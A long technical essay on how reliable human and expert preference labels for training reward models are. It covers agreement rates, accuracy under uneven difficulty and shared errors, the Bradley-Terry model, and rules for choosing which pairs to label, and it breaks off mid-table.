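Uneven difficulty also changes how much to trust two labels that agree. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* assumes uniform difficulty and estimates almost 92 percent accuracy on items where two annotators gave the same label. Under the clear-or-coin-toss model, with the same 67 percent agreement, many of the matches would be luck and accuracy on those items would be about 76 percent. The true accuracy is probably somewhere between, and I don't see a way to determine it from two labels per item.

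This holds even if annotators are careful on the hard pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreements in two preference datasets and found that over 75 percent involved things like verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. They attribute most disagreement to individual tastes. Errors in the responses were a factor in 14 percent of cases in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. The arithmetic still works if we read a pair's accuracy as the share of annotators whose taste matches the reference order. A "coin toss" is then a pair that splits annotators evenly, even if each would give the same label again.

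### Separating the cases with four labels

Could a developer find out where in the range a dataset falls by collecting more labels for each pair? A second label gives the agreement rate, which is 70 percent in both cases. A third doesn't help either. For one pair, the chance that every annotator gives the same label is

- (1 + d²)/2 with two annotators
- (1 + 3d²)/4 with three
- (1 + 6d² + d⁴)/8 with four

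With two or three annotators, the chance that they all agree depends only on the average of d², where d = 2q − 1. That average is 0.4 whether or not the pairs are equally hard. With four annotators, the chance also depends on the average of d⁴, which is 0.16 if all pairs are equally hard and 0.4 if every pair is either clear or a coin toss.

| Pattern of labels on one pair | All pairs equally hard | 40% clear, 60% coin tosses |
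|---|---|---|
| 2 labels: both agree | 70% | 70% |
| 3 labels: all agree | 55% | 55% |
| 4 labels: all agree | 44.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 labels: three against one | 42% | 30% |
| 4 labels: two against two | 13.5% | 22.5% |

The share of pairs on which all four annotators agree differs by only 3 percentage points between the two extremes, which would take many pairs to detect. The share of three-to-one splits is much more useful because it differs by 12 points. Its standard error is under 3 points on 300 pairs with four labels each, so 1,200 labels should be enough to separate the extremes.

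The general result comes from *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017), which considers a large collection of coins with unknown biases, each tossed t times. It shows that the tosses reveal only the averages of the first t powers of the biases. A third label can therefore add information when one answer is more common than the other, as when doctors test for a rare disease. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), the term that three annotators add contains a factor of 1 − 2μ, where μ is the share of items whose true label is "yes". Shuffling the responses makes μ one half, so the factor is zero and the third label adds nothing to the pairwise agreement rates.

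Real pairs won't match either extreme exactly, and four labels give only one more average. Tian and colleagues show that in the worst case, the error in the recovered spread of biases shrinks no faster than 1/t, even with unlimited coins. The fourth label still narrows the range of bits, and some four-label data already exist. MultiPref, one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, has labels from four annotators on each of about 10,000 pairs, but the table doesn't apply to it directly because those annotators could also declare a tie.

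More labels per item also make unanimity more convincing. Five annotators who each tossed a coin would all agree only one time in 16. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman give an example in which five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items. Kappa could be about 0.64, just under the 0.67 that computational linguists commonly require, yet only about 3.5 percent of the unanimous items would be unanimous by chance.

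### Mistakes that annotators share

All of these conversions assume that once the pair is given, one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and that on no pair are annotators wrong more often than right. People who share a bias can break both conditions. Let c be the amount by which the chance that both annotators are right exceeds q², its value under independence. Then

a = q² + (1 − q)² + 2c

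and a positive c produces agreement without accuracy. Uneven difficulty does this mildly. In the example with clear pairs and coin tosses, c is 0.06, which is why the accuracy was 70 percent and not 82.

A mistake that annotators share can cause a larger error. Suppose that on 20 percent of pairs the worse response contains a fluent error that fools everyone, and that on the rest each annotator is independently right 75 percent of the time. Annotators then agree on all of the affected pairs and 62.5 percent of the others, or 70 percent overall. The conversion formula again gives an accuracy of 82 percent and 0.31 bits. But the true accuracy is 60 percent, below the agreement rate, and a learner who can't tell which pairs are affected gets only 0.029 bits per label about the reference order. Each label carries more information, 0.119 bits, about what another annotator would choose.

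Extra labels from the same kind of annotator don't reveal the problem. If the 20 percent of pairs were instead so easy that everyone got them right, the agreement rate, the three-to-one splits and every other pattern of labels would be the same, but accuracy would be 80 percent and each label would carry 0.278 bits. The patterns depend only on even powers of d, so they can't distinguish a pair that everybody gets wrong from one that everybody gets right.

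It is harder to say how common such mistakes are. The bias toward long responses isn't universal. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators often want different amounts of detail, and verbosity was a factor in 38 and 44 percent of the disagreements they classified in the two datasets. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of a common direction, reporting that annotators' inconsistency in two datasets was systematic and biased one way. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If their mistakes had been independent and mostly canceled out, removing them would be unlikely to move the average that far.

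Shared mistakes may be a bigger problem when AI models do the labelling. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking such labels, lists response length, presentation order and a judge's preference for its own outputs among the influences on AI judges. It also warns that judges from the same model family or with the same training data can repeat each other's errors. When judges agree, the method considers two explanations, that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias, and updates the odds as new judgments arrive.

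Medical statisticians have the same problem when they estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests without knowing who is really ill. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) works out how results from three tests yield an accuracy for each, and finds that the estimates have no basis if the tests' errors aren't independent. Statisticians can model the dependence, but according to a summary of work by Albert and Dodd from NIH, the US medical research agency, the estimates then depend on which pattern of dependence is assumed, and the data can hardly ever show which pattern is right. In follow-up work, Albert and Dodd found that knowing the true diagnosis in even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed pattern.

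The equivalent for preference labels is to establish the reference order carefully for a sample of pairs and count how often ordinary labels match it. A hundred pairs would give the accuracy with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, enough to distinguish 60 percent from 80. But if whoever sets the reference order is fooled by the same fluent errors as the annotators, the check will count their shared mistakes as correct.

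## What reported expert agreement measures

GDPval's agreement rate of 70.8 percent is the average agreement between experts' verdicts on whether an AI model's work is better than a human professional's. Seven models attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three experts in the relevant occupation compared each attempt with the professional's version. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement.

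Converting this figure into information about the reference order takes four assumptions:

- Experts who had to pick a winner every time would agree about as often.
- The experts are equally accurate, and their mistakes are independent.
- All the comparisons are equally hard.
- The learner starts with even odds on which piece of work is better.

Each expert then matches the reference order 82 percent of the time, and one label carries 0.33 bits of information about which piece of work is better. It carries 0.13 bits about which piece another expert would choose.

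Without the assumption of equal difficulty, the first figure could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.42 bits. Ties could also lower it, because two experts who both call a tie count as agreeing completely. If both called a tie on 10 percent of comparisons, and the experts had to settle every tie by tossing a coin, they would agree 65.8 percent of the time and each label would carry 0.24 bits.

The even odds matter because one side of every comparison is a professional's work, and the weaker models usually lost. GPT-4o won only 12.5 percent of its comparisons. For a learner who knows that record and knows which piece is GPT-4o's, the outcome of a comparison has an entropy of 0.54 bits, before allowing for mistakes. Two experts who ignored the details and independently chose the professional's version seven times in eight would agree on 78 percent of these comparisons.

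Experts took an average of 109 minutes to judge a task for the first time. Patwardhan and colleagues value that time at $86, using median wages. If each label carries a third of a bit, getting one bit of information about which work is better takes about five and a half hours and costs about $260.

### Two older rates

Two earlier OpenAI projects reported similar rates among contractors. One was InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors, hired after doing well on a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, who had not taken the test and whose labels were not used in training, agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

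The screening test selected people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. They may notice more reasons to disagree, so the unscreened group was not necessarily more accurate.

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time, then broke each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference labels, but there are only 362,880 possible rankings, so the labels together carry at most 18.5 bits, or about half a bit each, even if the annotator never makes a mistake. The labels are redundant because if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. The researchers noticed this redundancy when their reward model overfitted after they shuffled the labels together as if they were separate observations.

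The other project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), collected labels on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Its agreement rates exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent. On one set of summaries, contractors agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Across the training data, contractors agreed with each other 72 percent of the time.

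If annotators make mistakes independently, the first two rates imply that the contractors were about 90 percent accurate and the researchers who had trained them about 84 percent. But the researchers' agreement rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Experts on deep-research reports

The clearest recent figures concern "deep research" systems, which search for sources and write long reports. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, compare 5,651 pairs of reports. Three experts judged each pair, and none could declare a tie. The guidelines suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and the researchers flagged any pair that took under three minutes.

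Two experts agreed on an average of 71.4 percent of the pairs, and Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.428. The two figures are consistent, since 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.428. Lv and colleagues write that the experts disagree on roughly 29 percent of the pairs, but that figure is how often two experts differ on average. All three experts chose the same report on 57.8 percent of the pairs, so at least one dissented on the other 42 percent.

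Agreement also varied by topic. The table converts each reported kappa into an agreement rate and then into bits, under the same assumptions as for GDPval.

| Topic | Kappa | Agreement rate | Bits about the reference order | Bits about another expert's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| All topics | 0.428 | 71% | 0.34 | 0.14 |
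| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% | 0.27 | 0.09 |

A label on a legal report carries about twice as much information about another expert's label as a label on an arts report does. The reference-order column is harder to interpret for the arts because its values depend on the assumption that the experts are all trying to find the same correct answer.

### Whether 71.4 percent is a ceiling

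Lv and colleagues call the 71.4 percent agreement rate a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. Their own model writes scoring criteria for each question, and a second model uses them to compare the two reports. The second model chose the experts' preferred report 65.7 percent of the time on pairs held out for testing. Lv and colleagues conclude that their model closes most of the gap to the upper bound, and that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs.

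A good enough model can predict experts better than they predict each other, because only one person's mistakes lower the agreement. Suppose each expert has an 82.7 percent chance of picking the better report in any pair, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts would then agree 71.4 percent of the time, but a model that always picked the better report would agree with each expert 82.7 percent of the time.

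The limit on a model's accuracy is lower if some pairs are harder than others. In the extreme case, experts are certain about 42.8 percent of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They still agree 71.4 percent of the time, and the best possible model is also right 71.4 percent of the time, because it gets every clear pair right and half of the others. Any other mixture gives a limit between this one and the limit for equally hard pairs, so the agreement rate is the lowest the limit could be.

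The comparison has a second problem. Lv and colleagues scored their model against the majority vote of three experts, which is less noisy than one expert's label, so the ceiling on the model's score can be even higher.

| | 42.8% clear pairs, the rest coin tosses | All pairs equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible model against one expert's label | 71.4% | 82.7% |
| Best possible model against a majority of three | 71.4% | 92.1% |
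| A fourth expert against a majority of three | 71.4% | 77.5% |

The model has closed 73 percent of the gap between chance (50 percent) and the lower ceiling, but only 37 percent of the gap between chance and the higher one. So the result doesn't show whether the model is close to its ceiling or has most of the gap left to close.

Lv and colleagues could test this with their existing data. The held-out set should contain roughly 240 pairs on which the experts split two to one. If experts were equally likely to choose either report in those pairs, no model can match the majority on more than about half of them. If all pairs are equally hard, the best model would match the majority on 82.7 percent of them. A score well above 50 percent on the split pairs would show that many of them contain a better report that one expert missed, or at least a report that most experts would prefer.

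The summarization study gives some evidence for the higher ceiling. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single contractor's label matched a researcher's 72 percent of the time, while the most common label among three contractors matched it 77 percent of the time. If all the disagreement had come from pairs on which people chose at random, combining three labels would not have raised the rate. If all pairs had been equally hard, the rate should have risen to about 78 percent. The observed rate is close to that, although it comes from a subset of the data and from much shorter texts than research reports.

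An agreement rate can easily be mistaken for a limit on how accurately a model can predict labels. InstructGPT's reward models predicted individual labels with 72.4 percent accuracy, which fell to 69.6 percent for contractors whose labels the models had not seen. The first figure almost equals the 72.6 percent rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, but the match may be a coincidence. If all pairs were equally hard, that agreement rate would allow accuracy of up to 84 percent.

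All these limits concern predicting experts, including any mistakes they share.

### Closer pairs produce less agreement

Agreement depends on which pairs are compared as well as on who compares them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank reports written by six deep-research systems in answer to computer science questions. Each expert read three reports at a time and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked each set of three.

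For two closely matched systems, one of them a variant of the other, the experts agreed on 55.3 percent of comparisons. For the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked systems they agreed on 73.1 percent. The experts and instructions were the same, so someone who saw only the two rates might wrongly conclude that the second group of annotators was more careful. (These rates can't go into the conversion formula, because a tie was a third possible verdict and counted as a disagreement when only one expert declared it.)

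The study has only 600 comparisons across 15 pairings of systems, or 40 per pairing on average, so each pairing's agreement rate has a standard error of roughly 7 or 8 points. Agreement also doesn't strictly fall as systems get closer in quality. It was 57.0 percent among the three best systems and 55.0 percent among all six, partly because one system's reports confused the experts.

The summarization study shows the same pattern. Researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from the same trained model, and about 80 percent of the time on the easiest, between a person's summary and one from a weaker model. If the comparisons within each group were equally difficult, a label from these researchers carried 0.23 bits about which summary is better in the hardest group and 0.49 bits, about twice as much, in the easiest.

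Hwang and colleagues' data also contain an apparent counterexample to treating expert agreement as a ceiling. On the most distinct pair of systems, an automatic judge matched the experts' verdicts 83.7 percent of the time, while the experts matched each other 73.1 percent of the time. If there were no ties and each expert independently chose the better system's report 84 percent of the time, two experts would agree on about 73 percent of pairs. A judge that always chose the better system's report, even without reading either report, would match an expert on 84 percent.

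This makes the similar rates across studies less meaningful than they look. GDPval, the deep-research study, InstructGPT and the summarization project all report agreement of 70 to 78 percent, but they compared very different kinds of pairs. In the deep-research study, Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, to avoid pairs with an obvious winner. GDPval compared models of widely varying ability with professionals, and agreement was highest for the weakest models. If the deep-research experts had judged GDPval's pairs, or GDPval's experts the deep-research pairs, the rates might have been very different.

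Agreement can also fall over time even if the annotators don't change. When a developer collects labels on pairs of responses from its latest model, the two responses are often nearly equal in quality. GDPval's agreement rate comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the experts would probably agree less often about models that come closer to matching professionals.

### Why annotators disagree

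An agreement rate counts every disagreement the same, whether an annotator misread a response or wanted something different, but the amount of information lost depends on the cause.

Careless mistakes are the easiest to correct. When the researchers in Stiennon et al. discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. This suggests that many disagreements came from details one person had missed. But people also influence each other when they talk, so the 95 percent can't be converted into accuracy. Careless labels may still be worth keeping, because the same team found that leaving out annotators with low agreement didn't improve the reward model, and that including low-confidence labels was better than omitting them.

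When two responses are nearly equal, more careful annotation may not make the label more reliable. In a follow-up to GDPval, experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In 23 percent of the ratings they judged GPT-5's work to be better, and in nearly half they called it acceptable but weaker. Labels on such pairs may be close to random, though that matters less if either response is acceptable.

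Other disagreements come from differences in what people want. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute most disagreement to individual tastes, found that annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11 percent of the pairs in one dataset and 15 percent in the other. Near-equality between the responses can't easily explain these cases. Besides length, common causes of disagreement included formatting, a factor in 20 and 32 percent of disagreements, and prompts open to more than one interpretation, a factor in 20 and 22 percent.

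Those percentages probably overstate the role of taste in disagreement overall, because the researchers excluded pairs on which every annotator had only a slight preference or none. That removed many near-equal pairs and left the clearer disagreements. The researchers also inferred the causes themselves from samples of 50 pairs per dataset, so one pair changes a percentage by two points.

An annotator may also have no settled preference before being asked. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion from whatever the question brought to mind. They found similar behavior in PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI responses out of 100. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model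 at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced in the first case and evasive in the second.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 cases in which scores had changed by at least 15 points and sorted them by likely cause. They attributed 57 percent to the absence of any real preference and 32 percent to preferences formed on the spot. Because the cases were selected for their large changes, these percentages don't show how common such causes are among labels in general. Scores can also change without reversing a choice. Someone who scores a greeting at 50 one day and 100 the next might still prefer it to a rude reply every time.

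Wording can have a similar effect. In a second dataset, annotators scored the harmfulness of requests, some of which had the same meaning in different words. On 16.7 percent of these matched requests, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator scored one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and the other at 0.

A preference formed on the spot can still carry information. If an annotator would choose A in 75 percent of the contexts where the question might come up, one label carries 0.19 bits about which response that person usually prefers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such labels can be reasonable, but they object to treating them the same way as labels with no preference behind them, or labels that depend on something the model shouldn't learn, such as which response came first.

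Asking the same annotator again helps separate these causes. Suppose two experts agree 71 percent of the time. If each would almost always repeat their own label, the disagreement comes mostly from differences between them. If each would reverse their own label 29 percent of the time, random variation within each person could explain all of it. The second request has to come after the annotator has forgotten the first, and it should change the order of the responses, because someone who always picks whichever response comes first would otherwise seem perfectly consistent.

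Hwang and colleagues asked experts to review passages whose relevance they had assessed differently from an automatic judge. The experts could keep their answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own answer only 15 to 17 percent of the time. They were more likely to switch on questions near their own field, and more likely to call the difference subjective on questions they had written about their own specialty. So some apparent differences in taste among less specialized annotators may be uncertainty about the subject.

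### What averaging discards

When people want different things, a label can carry no information about which response is better for everyone but a lot about the person who gave it. Suppose half of all annotators always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones. On pairs that differ mainly in length, two randomly chosen annotators agree half the time, as they would if they chose by coin toss. One annotator's label doesn't help predict another's, but it carries a full bit of information about whether the person who gave it prefers short or long answers, which predicts every later label they give on such pairs.

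Suppose 20 of these annotators each label 50 pairs. If a developer pools the 1,000 labels without names, they show only that opinion is divided. With names attached, the labels also contain 20 bits about the annotators' tastes, one for each person. Each annotator's first label provides that bit, and the other 49 labels can be predicted from it.

A majority vote discards this information too. If three of these annotators judge each pair, the winner depends on whether at least two of them like short answers. The developer records one clear preference per pair, but another three annotators could easily reverse it. In the deep-research study, the majority label overrode one expert on 42 percent of pairs. Lv and colleagues treat the vote as a way to absorb ambiguity. This works if the outvoted expert made a mistake, but if that expert wanted a different kind of report, the vote removes the evidence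 of that preference.

Experts seem to want different things from the same report. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to score separate qualities as well as choose a favorite. One expert's choices followed their scores for relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. With only about ten questions per expert, these profiles are rough, but they suggest that knowing which expert gave a label would help predict that expert's next one.

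Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels predicted a clear winner even on pairs that had split the annotators, with score gaps similar to those on pairs where everyone agreed. Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem. They then built reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. These were better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new models capture how much annotators differ, but not which annotators prefer which response.

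Recording who gave each label isn't enough if annotators read the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator might take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. All three could label consistently and agree about which responses are informative, supportive or practical, but still disagree about which are helpful. Training a separate model for each annotator would preserve a misunderstanding that a clearer instruction would have removed. Repeated labels wouldn't reveal it, because each annotator would give the same answer again, so the developer would have to ask them what they thought the word meant.

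## What the Bradley-Terry model says about direction and size

A pair's label accuracy has so far been a bare number. The Bradley-Terry model explains it by how much better one response is than the other. Every response has a score for its quality, and the reward gap is A's score minus B's. The probability that an annotator prefers A is then

P(A preferred) = σ(gap) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A gap of zero gives 50 percent, a gap of 0.85 gives 70 percent, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90 percent. If B is better the gap is negative, so a gap of −0.85 gives A a 30 percent chance. The gap is also the natural logarithm of the odds (here 7 to 3), which is why statisticians call it the log odds.

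Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). The model makes two strong assumptions: a single number captures the quality of each response, and the noise in a label depends only on the gap between the two responses' numbers. If the gap between two limericks is the same as the gap between two tax memos, annotators should therefore split in the same proportion on both pairs.

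Under the model, the odds of A over C also equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If annotators prefer A to B 70 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time, the odds of A over C are 49 to 9, a probability of 84.5 percent, even if no one has compared A with C. The model can't represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. It describes all 496 pairs among 32 items with 31 numbers, because only differences between the 32 scores matter.

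In the Bradley-Terry model, adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the gaps between scores. The scale of those gaps depends on annotator noise. A gap of 0.85 between responses A and B means that annotators choose A 70 percent of the time. If a hastier group chose A only 60 percent of the time, the gap fitted to their labels would be 0.41, even though the responses were the same.

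When the reference order follows the scores, label accuracy is σ(|gap|), where σ is the logistic function and the gap is the difference between the two scores. In the simplest case, 70 percent agreement implies 82 percent accuracy, which corresponds to a gap of 1.49.

### Why labels measure a gap best at an even split

Fisher information measures how precisely one observation lets us estimate a numerical quantity. For one Bradley-Terry label and the reward gap, it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the annotator prefers A. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half, even though a label at an even split carries no information about which response is better.

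As the gap changes, p changes at a rate of p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split. The label's variance is also p(1 − p), so labels are noisiest there too. Fisher information is the square of the rate divided by the variance. This equals p(1 − p), so a label still carries the most information about the gap at an even split.

After n labels on pairs with the same gap, the estimate of the gap has a standard error of about

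1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

At p = 0.7, each label has a Fisher information of 0.21, so reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes about 119 labels. Even then, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.46 to 1.24, which means annotators could prefer A from 61 to 78 percent of the time.

Finding the direction is much easier. Suppose a learner knows that the gap is either +0.85 or −0.85. A label for A multiplies the odds of +0.85 by 7/3, and a label for B divides them by 7/3. On the logarithmic scale, each label moves the odds up or down by 0.847. If A really is better, 70 percent of the moves are upward, and the average move is

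0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.339 nats

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses, which is the rate at which evidence for the true direction builds up. It differs from the 0.119 bits that a label of 70 percent accuracy carries about the reference order. Those 0.119 bits are how much the first label reduces the uncertainty of a learner who starts with even odds. At this gap, a majority vote of 15 independent labels is correct about which response is better 95 percent of the time.

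| P(A preferred) | Gap | Fisher information about the gap | Labels for a standard error of 0.2 | Nats per label for telling the gap from its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 104 | 0.081 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.21 | 119 | 0.339 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.16 | 156 | 0.832 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.09 | 278 | 1.758 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 2,525 | 4.503 |

The last two columns both rise as the gap widens, which means labels become worse at measuring the gap's size but better at showing its direction.

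Labels are most sensitive to small changes in the gap when it is near zero, but they give little evidence there about its direction. Fisher information measures how well labels can be used to distinguish two gaps a fixed small distance apart, such as 0.8 and 0.9. Finding the direction means distinguishing a gap g from −g, and these are only 2g apart. For small g, the evidence per label is about ½ × 0.25 × (2g)², or g²/2, so halving the gap cuts the evidence about direction to a quarter.

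At the large-gap end of the table, almost any label shows which response is better. But raising the gap from 4.6 to 5.6 moves the preference rate only from 99 to 99.6 percent, and detecting that change takes thousands of labels.

### One label and the size of the gap

A single label can carry no information at all about the gap's absolute size. Suppose the learner thinks either response is equally likely to be better, whatever the size of the gap. If the size is s, the probability of a label for A is

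½σ(s) + ½σ(−s) = ½

because σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s). The label is a fair coin toss whether s is 0.1 or 10, so seeing it can't change what the learner believes about s. Everything the label carries about the gap is about its direction.

A label also carries information about the size of the gap if the learner already leans one way. Suppose A is known to be better, and the gap is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2. Annotators would choose A 55 percent of the time in the first case and 88 percent in the second. A label for A is therefore evidence for the larger gap, and one label carries about 0.10 bits of information about which size is correct.

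Reward models learn the size of a preference from how consistently one kind of response wins across labels on related pairs. They convert that consistency into a score difference, which measures the size correctly only if consistency and size are related as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Comparing two identical responses is useless, even though the current reward model rates the pair as even. A developer with a budget for 1,000 expert labels therefore needs more than an even rating to choose which pairs to label.

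*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) treats a response's score as a weighted sum of features, which in practice come from the reward model's last layer. A label's Fisher information about the weights is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response is preferred, multiplied by a matrix built from the difference between the two responses' features. A pair is informative if the responses differ a lot in their features and the outcome is still in doubt. Shen and colleagues compare a pair whose outcome is nearly certain to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

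A response's score might depend on accuracy and brevity. If one response is more accurate and the other is shorter, an even split in the labels shows that the two advantages are worth about the same. A thousand such pairs would establish this precisely, but they wouldn't show whether either quality matters much. To learn that, the developer also needs pairs that differ in accuracy alone. D-optimal design chooses the set of pairs whose combined Fisher information matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if any combination of weights remains unmeasured.

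Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, using three open language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round a rule chose 125 to 1,000 pairs to label, and the researchers retrained the reward model on the results. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by D-optimal design ranked test responses more accurately than those trained on the most even pairs or on the pairs with the largest predicted gap. D-optimal design was also more stable, and it worked better with small batches and frequent retraining.

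The labels in these experiments came from existing reward models, though, not people. The results show that the choice of pairs matters when a fixed scoring rule produces the labels, but not how much of the advantage would remain if annotators found some of the chosen pairs too subtle to judge.

As in Houlsby and colleagues' method, a pair with an even predicted split is worth labelling only if the split reflects the learner's own uncertainty. If the learner thinks the gap is equally likely to be +3 or −3, one label carries 0.72 bits about which it is. In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019), Canal, Massimino and colleagues therefore choose, among pairs with an even predicted split, the one whose gap is most uncertain. In simulations of people choosing between items, this rule needed fewer questions than random selection to estimate their tastes.

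Canal and colleagues also prove that if a person's taste is a point in a space with d dimensions, the lowest achievable typical error halves only once every d labels, whichever selection rule is used. This is because each label carries at most one bit, and halving the error in each of d directions takes d bits.

#### Direction or size

D-optimal design aims to estimate the weights precisely, but developers don't always need that precision. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a learner that only has to identify the better response in each pair. Suppose its confidence interval for one gap runs from 1 to 4, and for another from −0.3 to 0.5. The first interval is much wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the direction is already settled. The next label should go to the second pair, because its interval includes zero.

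Their rule picks the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most before it excluded zero. They compare it with a rule based only on interval width, in a case with d unrelated pairs where one gap is a small number ε and the rest are 1. The width rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels, and theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

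Half of those 200 labels go to the pair with the smallest gap. This makes sense if every ordering must be correct, but a developer who would accept either of two nearly equal responses could stop collecting labels earlier.

Whether the size of a score difference matters depends on how the developer will use the scores. To pick the best of 500 responses to one prompt, a reward model only has to put them in the right order. In reinforcement learning, training may lower the reward a little on one kind of prompt to raise it more on another. Errors in the sizes can then make training favor the wrong trade-off, even if every pair is in the right order.

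The best rule for choosing which pairs to compare depends on how noisy the annotators are. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated teachers ranking student work by comparing it in pairs. Choosing the most uncertain comparisons gave the best rankings at low and moderate noise, but at the highest noise levels, a rule that tried to spread the estimated scores apart did better. The gains over choosing pairs at random may be small if the language model is already good. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which tests one such rule against random choice with the same number of labels, notes that simple baselines can be surprisingly competitive when a model has strong prior knowledge.

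### Differences that annotators don't notice

All of these rules rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption that noise depends only on the gap. Xing drops it. In Xing's model, the log odds of preferring A are

η + β × gap

where β is the attention factor and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the longer response. The form comes from the economics of rational inattention, in which people pay attention only as far as it seems worth the effort. If attention is costly, β is small. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which β is 1 and η is 0 for every pair.

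When β and η are known, the Fisher information about the gap is β²p(1 − p), and the evidence about direction depends on β times the gap. At the earlier gap of 0.85, halving the attention β means annotators choose the better response 60 percent of the time instead of 70. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.2 then takes about 418 labels instead of 119, and the evidence per label about direction falls from 0.339 to 0.088 nats.

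In practice nobody knows β, the attention factor. If annotators choose A 55 percent of the time, the log odds are about 0.2, which is the product of β and the gap. The gap could be 0.2 with β at 1, or 4 with β at 0.05. In the first case the responses are nearly equal, and in the second A is far better but few annotators notice why. Both cases produce the same proportion of labels for A, so we couldn't tell them apart from any number of labels on this pair.

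The default makes this worse, because a 70 percent preference for A could come from a gap of 0.85 and no default, or from a default of 0.85 and no gap. Xing proves that if defaults can take any value, every possible set of scores is consistent with the labels. If there are no defaults but attention can vary between pairs, any set of scores that agrees with the majority on each pair is consistent with the labels. A larger reward model doesn't help, because the labels don't contain the information needed to choose among these sets of scores.

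Selecting informative pairs doesn't help either. A rule that favors even splits may send experts many pairs with hidden differences, and their labels will be close to random until they notice those differences. Rereading the responses, checking facts or consulting a list of likely errors could help more, provided it raises β.

### A ranking that comes out backwards

If β is the same for every pair, the fitted scores shrink or stretch together and their order stays correct. If β varies between pairs, the order can be wrong. Xing shows this with three responses, A, B and C, whose true scores are 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and annotators compare the three pairs equally often.

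| Pair | True gap | Attention factor | Log odds for the better response | How often annotators prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
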